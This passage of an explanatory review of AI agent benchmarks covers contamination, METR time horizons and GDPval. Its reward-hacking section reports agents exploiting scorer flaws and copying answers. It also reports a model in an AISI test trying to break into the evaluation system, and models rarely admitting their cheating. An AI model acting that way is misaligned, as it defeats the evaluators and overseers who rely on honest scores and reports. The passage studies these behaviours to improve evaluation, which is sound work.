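Contamination means that a model's training data included a benchmark's tasks or answers, so the model can recall answers instead of working them out. Benchmarks built from public material are especially prone to this. The programmers' own fix for every SWE-bench task, for example, was public before the benchmark existed.

Auditors struggle to measure contamination from run logs, because recalling an answer leaves few traces. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) labelled 53 runs by hand on Frontier Science, an OpenAI benchmark of scientific problems. In three runs (about 6%), the agent used no tools and appeared to answer from memory. This figure is a rough indication of contamination at best, because the sample was small and the researchers did not search the training data.

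Agents with web access can also look answers up, which has the same effect on the score but is easier to prevent. Hamin and Edelman report that models' scores fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks. Blocking a site doesn't stop a model from using answers it has already memorised. To prevent that, evaluators need tasks that have never been public, though these work only until they leak.

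### Reward hacking

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a coding agent that attacks benchmarks to find out how much cheating they allow. BenchJack first finds where the scorer relies on something the tested agent can influence. It then lists the flaws and writes a program that earns the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The program may use only the information and actions available to an agent in a normal run.

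BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten benchmarks. Its programs earned near-perfect scores on nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, OSWorld and WebArena, and scored below 90% only on AgentBench, a mixed collection of tasks. Wang and colleagues sort the flaws into eight classes. The two most damaging are when the agent and the scorer share an environment and when the scorer relies on output that the agent can alter. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in the benchmark, so one careless design decision can matter more than dozens of badly written tasks.

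Wang and colleagues also had a second coding agent patch the flaws. The patches stopped nearly all the original attacks, but when BenchJack attacked again, it could still cheat on most of the benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable because fixing them would require redesigning how the agent and scorer are separated. On four benchmarks with sounder designs, BenchJack could cheat on fewer than 10% of tasks after three rounds of attack and repair, and on none in WebArena and OSWorld, though a different attacker might still succeed.

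BenchJack's results show what an agent could do if it tried to cheat, but establishing that a published score came from cheating requires evidence from actual runs. Wang and colleagues give the example of IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the fixes from the projects' version history. If it would have failed those tasks without copying, its score would have been about 61%.

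Shao and colleagues looked for such cases in the logs of 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. Their method, HackDetect, uses a language model to look for three things: the benchmark exposed a shortcut, the agent used it, and the scorer gave credit for the result. An agent that opens a file of answers and then ignores it does not count. Where they had a fair comparison, they also calculated the inflation as

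G = S(exploit) − S(intended)

where S(exploit) is the score with the shortcut and S(intended) is the score on the same task without it, both between 0 and 1.

On Frontier Science, HackDetect flagged 331 of 494 successful runs, or 67%. In most of these, the agent had found the scientific paper behind the problem and copied its solution. The score therefore doesn't show whether the agent could have worked out the answer itself, though searching the web is ordinary behaviour and may break no rule. Runs that closely matched the paper averaged 0.850 and the others 0.403, a difference (G) of 0.447. In the other four comparisons, G ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. In the most extreme one, the scorer had given full marks to an empty submission. All five are individual cases for which a comparison existed, so they don't show how inflated scores are on average.

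HackDetect also flagged two thirds of the 36 runs on AutoLab, but at most 22% on any other benchmark and none on five. Even the lower figures need careful interpretation, because for five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, Shao and colleagues examined only runs that already looked suspicious. In the hand-labelled sample, HackDetect missed 9 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine ones, so the 67% for Frontier Science is probably too low.

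*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), has a narrower scope and covers the institute's own hacking tests. AISI counts an action as cheating if it breaks the rules or goes outside the scope of the task. Every model that AISI examined tried to cheat in some runs. In one test, which a configuration error had made impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing results and believes that no successful cheating has inflated them. Cheating did significantly affect an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a research organisation that tests agents.

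Asking a model afterwards is not a reliable way to detect cheating. The models AISI questioned described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, though this seems to vary with the test. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a study by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit justification. Monitoring a model's reasoning would catch many cases but miss a good share.

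Cheating rates differ widely between models. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published results for 25 scenarios involving complex tasks in which an agent can score well through a loophole without finishing the work. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Press reports don't break the rates down by type of task. In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan argues that the rate should be very close to zero, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day in ordinary work.

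These rates depend heavily on the scenarios. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a benchmark by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Opus 5.5 again did well, but it cheated 11% of the time. The next best model, Muse Spark 1.3, cheated 39% of the time. Any OpenAI model in that comparison must therefore have cheated at least that often, whereas OpenAI's models took the top four places in Gray Swan's comparison. Grok and Gemini models did badly in both. A buyer can probably trust a large gap that appears in both tests, but not the percentages.

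### Models that recognise a test

Recognising a test can lower a model's score, as it probably did for Claude Fable 5.2 on Vending-Bench. Recognition could also make a model look better than it is, for example if the model cheats less when it suspects that the test measures cheating.

Agents' awareness that they are being tested is the least well measured of the four faults. MIRI cites an Anthropic post from March 2026 about Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being evaluated on BrowseComp, a test of web research. None of the four large audits measures how much this awareness changes scores. HackDetect, for example, looks for shortcuts that earned credit, so it would not flag an agent that was just more careful than usual. Evaluators could compare scores on the same tasks with and without signs of a test, but they would first have to know which signs the model notices.

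### Ranking agents by how well their rank transfers

Even if every fault in a benchmark were repaired, its results might not carry over to new tasks. Patel and colleagues propose ranking agents by predictive validity to address this problem. Their main evidence is the 149-team contest, which had public and hidden tasks in industrial maintenance, such as diagnosing faults in cooling equipment. The organisers describe the contest in detail in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026).

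All teams used the same language model, Llama 3 70B. In the planning track they could change only how the agent planned its work, and in the execution track only how it carried out a given plan. The contest thus compared scaffolds, and its results don't show whether model rankings transfer. Each entry ran on 11 public scenarios, and each team's best entry then ran on 11 hidden ones with unfamiliar equipment.

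The correlation of −0.13 between public and hidden ranks in execution has a wide confidence interval because there were only 13 teams. The usual approximation transforms the correlation with the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which gives it a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of teams. For 13 teams, the standard error is 0.32, and the 95% interval for the correlation is about −0.64 to 0.45. The data are consistent with a moderate positive relationship, no relationship, or a negative one. For the correlation of 0.69 in planning, with 20 teams, the same calculation gives an interval of about 0.36 to 0.87, so the ranks almost certainly agree to some extent, but the agreement could be weak or strong.

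The scores were also noisy. With 11 scenarios, each is worth about 9 points. If a team has a 55% chance of passing each one, its score has a standard error of 15 points. The public leader in execution fell from 73% to 45% on the hidden scenarios, but luck alone would move about one team in five that far. Random errors of this size push a correlation towards zero even when some teams are better than others. Choosing each team's best public entry also favours lucky entries, which may explain part of the 11-point fall in average planning scores.

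The contest's own scorer was broken. One component was supposed to count for 10% of the final score, but the organisers put it on a scale from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100, so it barely counted. Correcting the scale would have swapped the top two teams. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues tried 80 combinations of weights and scales, and the official winner came first in only 44% of them.

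*Beyond Static Leaderboards* offers three ways to test whether a ranking transfers. The mildest uses held-out scenarios of the same kind. A harder one ranks agents on some types of equipment and tests them on another. In the hardest, evaluators reword the tasks, rename equipment or add irrelevant details without changing what the agent has to do. Patel and colleagues then combine the results into one score for each agent c:

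PV(c) = α·M(c) − β·σ(c) − γ·IQR(c)

M(c) is the agent's average score on the original test, σ(c) is the standard deviation of its rank across the three kinds of transfer test, and IQR(c) is the spread of the middle half of its scores on individual scenarios. An agent with a high average loses points if its rank or its scenario scores vary widely. Evaluators would choose the weights α, β and γ on held-out scenarios so that the score best predicts ranks on the other two transfer tests.

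There is some reason to expect such tests to reveal problems. Patel and colleagues describe a benchmark for predicting equipment failures on which the pass rate was 84% for bearings and 43% for motors. Phrasing the requests more vaguely, as operators might, reduced the pass rate from 81% to 49%. Absolute scores fell in both cases, but the ranking of agents may have stayed the same.

Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the score. They also haven't settled its weights or form. The last term may need work because, if scenarios are pass or fail, IQR(c) is 1 for an agent that passes half of them and 0 for one that passes almost none, so the weaker agent escapes the penalty. They commit to conditions that would refute their position. For example, they would accept that ordinary leaderboards transfer well enough if the original and new rankings correlated at 0.85 or more on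 at least two of the three transfer tests. Even a good result would show only that one test predicts another, because they have no data linking any ranking to outcomes at real sites, such as how often operators overrule the agent or how many false alarms it raises.

### When faults change the order or the trend

A flawed benchmark can still rank models correctly if its faults affect them all equally. If 10% of the tasks are impossible, agents that would otherwise score 40% and 60% get 36% and 54%. Both scores are too low, but the ranking is unchanged. The copying on Frontier Science may be a fault of this kind. HackDetect flagged 65% of GPT-5.5's successful runs and 70% of Kimi K2.6's, a difference that could be due to chance.

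Benchmark faults can change how models rank when they help some models more than others. Cheating rates range from 0.8% to 62.8%, so a weaker model could overtake a stronger one on a benchmark with loopholes. Contamination can also change rankings because developers train on different data, and so can differences in how often models recognise that they are being tested. Broken scorers sometimes have the same effect. For example, a test that rewards inaction favours cautious agents, and one that accepts incomplete fixes favours agents that write them.

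A benchmark must meet a stricter standard to measure trends over time than to rank models, because a fault can change the apparent speed of progress without changing the ranking. A fixed share of impossible tasks puts a ceiling on scores, and progress seems to stall as agents approach it. Websites that change after a benchmark's release make later agents look worse than they are. Contamination tends to have the opposite effect, since later models have had more chance to train on published answers. Repairing a benchmark can cause a jump in the trend that doesn't reflect any change in the agents, unless evaluators rerun older agents on the repaired version.

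Reward hacking can severely distort a trend. Suppose one model never cheats and solves 40% of the tasks, while its successor solves 50% honestly and passes a fifth of the rest by cheating. The successor scores 60%, so a real gain of 10 points looks like 20. If developers later train the cheating away, the next model could improve by another 10 points and show no gain.

The evidence doesn't support a standard correction for cheating. Hamin and Edelman describe a study in which more capable models generally cheated more on deliberately impossible tasks. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and attempted cheating, and suspects that training methods matter more. In Gray Swan's results, some of the strongest models cheated least. Removing the effect of cheating from a trend therefore requires checking each model's runs separately.

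## Task length as a common scale: time horizons

Benchmark percentages are a poor way to follow progress over several years, because 60% on one benchmark is not comparable to 60% on another, and scores stop rising once a test is saturated. The research organisation METR instead measures agents by the length of tasks they can complete, defined as the time a skilled person needs. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which a curve fitted to its results predicts a 50% chance of success. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

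A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page with its published estimates.

### From timed people to a fitted curve

METR starts by building tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person anywhere from seconds to more than eight hours, and a program scores each result. Each task has to be one coherent piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system can be a long task, because each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they already tried.

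METR then pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, report that there were usually about four attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate instead.

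These contractors start each task without knowing the project. METR therefore describes a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and expects someone who already knows the project to need less time.

To test an agent, METR first tries scaffolds and settings on a small set of development tasks. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger test set, with limits on tokens and time. Programs and people search the runs for reward hacking, several reviewers examine the suspicious ones, and METR rescores the runs in which the agent cheated. The process takes at least one to two weeks per model.

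The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which converts human time into a predicted chance of success:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(h / t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and b is the slope. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds. When t equals h, the right side is zero, so p is 50%. Each doubling of t lowers the log odds by b. METR chooses the h and b that best fit the agent's results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) counts about 80 families of similar tasks, with 1 to 20 tasks in each. METR gives less weight to tasks from large families so that those families don't dominate the fit.

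Suppose an agent has a 16-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6. A 2-hour task is three halvings below 16 hours, so the log odds of success are 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, and p is 1 / (1 + e^−1.8), or about 86%. A 64-hour task is two doublings above 16 hours, so the log odds are −1.2 and p is about 23%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the odds of success are 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, and 1.386 / 0.6 = 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 2.31 halvings below 16 hours, or about 3.2 hours.

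The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that can differ greatly. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose time horizon it estimated at the time to be about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. So 50% may not be the chance of success on a particular two-hour task, and a second run will often end the same way as the first.

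METR estimates the margin of error by bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws task families, tasks and runs at random from its own data and refits the curve each time. The 95% interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

The logistic curve is just a convenient shape, and METR has no theory behind it of why agents fail more often on longer tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple theory in 2025. For every minute of human work that a task contains, the agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake. Its chance of success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon h as the half-life:

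p = 2^(−t/h)

Setting p to 0.8 gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8), so the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon for every agent. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the agent would have an 80% horizon of just over 5 hours, compared with 3.2 hours under the logistic curve above.

| Human time for the task | Logistic curve, slope 0.6 | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 97% | 99% |
| 2 hours | 86% | 92% |
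| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 64 hours | 23% | 6% |
| 256 hours | 8% | 0.002% |

The two curves are fairly close for tasks shorter than the horizon but completely different for much longer tasks, for which evaluators have the least data.

Claude Opus 4.5 fit Ord's ratio poorly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. With a constant failure rate, the model's 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes.

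Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that analysts then fitted Weibull curves, p = exp(−(t/s)^κ), where p is the probability of completing a task of length t, s sets the time scale and κ determines how the risk of failure changes during the task. The risk is constant if κ is 1 and falls if κ is below 1. Hamilton found a κ of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. In 2026 Ord gave up his hypothesis and concluded that the failure rate declines as a task goes on. If he is right, an agent halfway through a long job is less likely to fail in the next minute than one that has just started.

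Zhao objects that we cannot infer this from a horizon curve, because the curve compares different tasks instead of tracking progress through a single task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour, half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours, and the failure rate within each task is constant. The agent fails 27% of the one-hour tasks. But when the tasks grow from eight hours to nine, its success rate drops only from 35.5% to 34.0%, a loss of about 4.5% of its successes, because it was already failing nearly all the hard ones. Judging by the average alone, the agent's failure rate would seem to fall over time. Zhao proves that any logistic curve with a slope below 0.69 is compatible with a falling, constant or rising failure rate within tasks.

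Repeated runs of the same task can help to show whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, the agent is as likely to pass a one-hour task twice as to pass a two-hour task once, since both require two hours of work at the same risk of failure. The curve for passing twice (pass^2) is then the curve for passing once, shifted by one doubling of task length. The agent in the worked example would pass a 16-hour task twice 35% of the time, which is also its chance of passing a 32-hour task once. A shift of more than one doubling would be evidence that the failure rate falls during a task, and a smaller shift would be evidence that it rises.

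In METR's data, no model had a shift clearly above one doubling. For the five leading models in the original data, the 95% interval was entirely below one doubling when Zhao compared runs from different batches. This counts against Ord's revised view, although in the newer data the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The test also requires assumptions that can't be checked with these data, in particular that a long task is like a short one continued for longer. A small shift might also mean only that human time is a loose measure of a task's difficulty for an agent.

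Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of how often agents succeed four times in a row. The 50% horizon for four straight successes was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for one. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would have a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row on tasks of about seven hours.

The shape of the curve may hardly matter for ranking models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both the logistic curve and exponential decay to results on mathematical programming problems. The two fits produced very similar rankings of the models and horizons of the same order of magnitude.

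### Results since March 2025

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that OpenAI's o3 had reached around 110 minutes. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also removed or corrected tasks that were confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on, and retested 14 models. The table gives some of the results, and a later result for Claude Opus 4.6.

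| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | 95% interval (1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
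| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

Most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals, but they were lower for the oldest models and higher for the newest, so progress looked faster. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. For those released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. Since 2019 as a whole, it stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

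The choice of starting year matters even more than the choice of tasks. The same release gives doubling times of 196 days, which multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, and 89 days, which multiplies it by about 17.

Individual time horizon estimates are also imprecise. In a January 2026 METR note on the limits of the method, Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to do well or badly on the same tasks. Even so, he sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one. The evaluation software also adds some noise. When METR ran the original tasks on two systems, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes on the first and 78 on the second, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 122 and 164.

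The larger suite was soon too easy as well. Cotra (2026) works at METR, but in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* she doesn't take its 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and METR often had to guess how long people would need for them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the estimate's interval reaches 66 hours because METR can put an upper limit on an agent's horizon only if the agent fails enough tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. Its estimated horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact.

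On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The model's 80% horizon was still within the reliable range, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives it as 4 hours. METR had not published horizons for several other strong models of the time, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so its chart is not a complete record of the leading models.

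*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version that METR released on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this version adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

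Some time-horizon figures for the strongest models of late 2026 are projections from other benchmarks. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd derived it from Anthropic's capability index, which summarises each model's scores on many tests as a single number. The estimate depends on the assumption that the index and the time horizon still rise together at task lengths where few people have tested this relationship.

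### Horizons outside METR's software tasks

An agent's time horizon depends on the kind of work. Kwa reports that METR found fairly similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use, where an agent has to navigate a screen. He attributes the gap to problems such as poor perception. At that ratio, agents with a one-hour horizon for software would have a horizon of about 36 to 90 seconds for visual computer use. He also estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

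METR found similar exponential growth across the domains. If the growth rates are the same, a gap in horizons can be expressed as a delay. A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, which would take three to four years at the original seven-month pace and around two years at the 131-day pace. This is only a rough guide, because a single advance in how models process images could close much of the gap. The comparison also predates most recent gains on OSWorld, the benchmark of ordinary desktop work, so the current gap may be smaller.

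Even within programming, growth rates can differ. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that announced the original results, the horizon on SWE-bench Verified doubled in under three months, more than twice as fast as on METR's own tasks. The human times for SWE-bench Verified were estimates, so the difference could come from the tasks, the time estimates or both.

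*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the method to a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems, and a single curve fits the results from June 2023 to February 2026 well. But its time scale has a similar complication. Language models estimated how long a median AI researcher would need without AI help, while METR let people use language models on some of its tasks, which shortens the human times and so lowers the horizons. An hour therefore represents different amounts of work on the two scales.

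The method fails if longer tasks aren't harder for agents. If success is unrelated to length, the slope b is zero and no task length separates what the agent can do from what it can't. On SWE-Lancer, the benchmark of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should be a decent proxy for working time, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why the correlation is missing.

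METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A claim that AI has a 16-hour horizon therefore needs to specify the domain, and most occupations have no measured horizon.

### Messy work and missing timings

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They have clear instructions, require no knowledge of earlier conversations, and produce results that a program can score. In *Against the METR graph*, an essay in Transformer, Witkin draws the main evidence on this point from METR's own paper. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for "messiness", a set of features that make a task more like difficult real-world work, and divided the tasks that take a minute or more into a messier half and a less messy half. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that METR should have made this its headline result, and that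 the original graph became influential because it left out this difficulty.

METR accepts much of this. It says that agents do worse on messier tasks and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Kwa adds that the problem is hard to fix because AI companies can train a model on any task that a program can grade. To avoid overestimating real performance, a benchmark would have to be more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, and building one is difficult for a small nonprofit.

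The 30% figure is out of date because the comparison used models available in March 2025. Whether the penalty for messiness is changing will matter for longer. If messy work always cuts the horizon by a factor of ten, the measured horizons are too long for such work but the doubling time is still right. The trend is misleading too if the penalty grows as models train on more gradable tasks. Naam argues from AI companies' internal records that the penalty is growing.

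Human timings are scarcest for the longest tasks, where they matter most. In Time Horizon 1.1, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR estimated the times for the rest. Kwa argues that the long-run trend still holds because the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000. When METR simulated random errors in the human times, they made little difference, and even errors that grow with task length wouldn't change the doubling time much.

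He is less confident about recent changes in the trend. His colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that if METR has systematically misjudged the length of long tasks, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. Suppose METR's times were twice as long as they should be for tasks near the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, but correct for those near the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Between these two models, both released in 2025, the horizon grew from 60 to 320 minutes, or 2.4 doublings. Correcting the error would leave 1.4 doublings. The same correction would remove only one of the 6.5 doublings since GPT-4.

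Other choices about how to measure human times mostly move all the horizons together. Using the ordinary average would lengthen the human times by about 25%. Counting failed attempts as evidence that a task takes longer would also lengthen them, while timing the best engineers at AI companies would shorten them. Kwa thinks METR's choices are reasonable and that consistency matters more than the particular convention.

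### Why 50%?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, an early critic of the graph, wrote in *The latest AI scaling graph* that some of it makes sense and some doesn't. The 50% success threshold is easy to criticize, since few employers would keep someone who failed at half of their assignments. Kwa agrees that a horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can delegate all shorter tasks. Some work is worth automating only at success rates above 98%, especially if mistakes are serious or hard to spot. He adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation. The agent may need help half as often, but it will probably fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to fix.

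METR uses 50% largely for practical reasons. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every model would have a 99% horizon of zero. Extending the fitted curve cannot replace those tasks. For the agent with the 16-hour horizon, the logistic curve gives a 99% horizon of under 5 minutes, while assuming a constant failure rate gives about 14 minutes. Because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at a similar pace, METR expects high-reliability horizons to do so too.

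The 80% horizon is less reliable than it looks, because the logistic curve has only two adjustable parameters and can't fit an agent's results on short and long tasks separately. If a new model solves more of the very long tasks, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter, which can shorten the 80% horizon even if the model is no worse at short tasks. This may be part of the reason for Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.4. With the same 50% horizon and a slope of 0.6, its 80% horizon would have been 58 minutes. The 80% figure is therefore weak evidence for The Decoder's conclusion that the model excels mainly at longer tasks.

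Reanalyses confirm how sensitive this number is. Zhao reports that Moss allowed tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty, and distinguished success on a typical task from average success over all tasks of that length. These changes moved the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's model predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures when every agent had the same slope. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so it contains no separate information about how reliable a particular agent is.

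### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for agents by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They used item response theory, a family of statistical methods from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of the questions together. In their main model, agent j's chance of solving task i depends on

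log(p / (1 − p)) = α_j − β × θ_i

where α_j reflects the agent's ability, θ_i is the task's difficulty for agents, and β is a common slope. The difficulty θ_i is the sum of a smooth function of human time, an effect shared by the task's family, and a deviation for the individual task. METR's method in effect makes that function a straight line in the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead let the data determine its shape, with the one condition that longer tasks can't be easier on average.

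The resulting curve is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are, on average, hardly more difficult for agents than tasks that take people 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. The model with this curve also predicted held-out results better than the straight-line version.

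METR had considered this kind of change in its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, and thought that letting difficulty differ from human time was relatively unlikely to move the horizons outside their published intervals. Those intervals are wide, so the horizons could still shift considerably within them. Nguyen and Fithian question what a doubling of the horizon means, not whether horizons have grown exponentially. Their objection affects a large part of the recent record. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon on Time Horizon 1.1 rose from 3.5 to 320 minutes. About 3.1 of those 6.5 doublings came before the 30-minute mark, where longer tasks are barely harder for agents.

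Kwa defends the long-run slope, which he gives as one doubling every six to seven months, and the straight-line projection that agents would reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours) around 2030. He doesn't defend the exact horizon of any one model. The flat stretch has a limited effect on a slope measured from seconds to hours, but it makes the faster doubling times since 2023 harder to interpret, because those trends start with GPT-4, at the bottom of the stretch. The leading models had passed that stretch by the end of 2024, when OpenAI released o1, which had a horizon of about 40 minutes. Their later doublings are on the straighter part of the scale, where METR has few human timings to check the scale against.

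## Professional work graded by people

METR, quoted in Transformer, acknowledges that automatic scoring restricts the form a solution can take, so tasks tend to be less open-ended and depend less on sensible judgment. No program can reliably determine whether a legal memo is sound or whether a client would accept a logo. Some evaluators therefore pay people to judge the agent's work as a colleague or client would.

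### GDPval: a blind comparison with a professional

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws its tasks from occupations with a large share of American wages. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, it includes about five occupations with the largest total wages, among those in which at least 60% of the tasks are digital. GPT-4o classified the tasks, using a US Department of Labor database. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and software developers, together earn about $3 trillion a year.

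Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks from their own past work. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a deliverable, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published results come from a subset of 220, five for each occupation. Half of these would take a professional five hours or more, and the longest would take 100 hours.

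Another expert in the same occupation grades each task by reading the request and the files, then ranking two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each model does every task three times and three experts grade each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The main score is the share of comparisons in which graders rated the model's work as good as or better than the professional's. Because ties count in the model's favour, equal quality would give a score a little above 50%. The experts could sometimes guess which deliverable came from a model, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

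At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win rate, at 47.6%. GPT-5 had 39.0% and GPT-4o, released in 2024, had 12.5%. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, so the best score rose from just under parity to far above it within six months.

Models can score well for different reasons. Claude Opus 4.1 was especially good at layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Someone who cares more about accurate figures than formatting might have preferred GPT-5, despite its lower score. Formatting was also easy to improve. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares, and prompting it to check its files as images removed them all. The same prompt raised GPT-5's win rate by about 5 percentage points.

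Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a professional would save by trying the model first. The professional reviews the model's work and redoes the task from scratch if the work isn't good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

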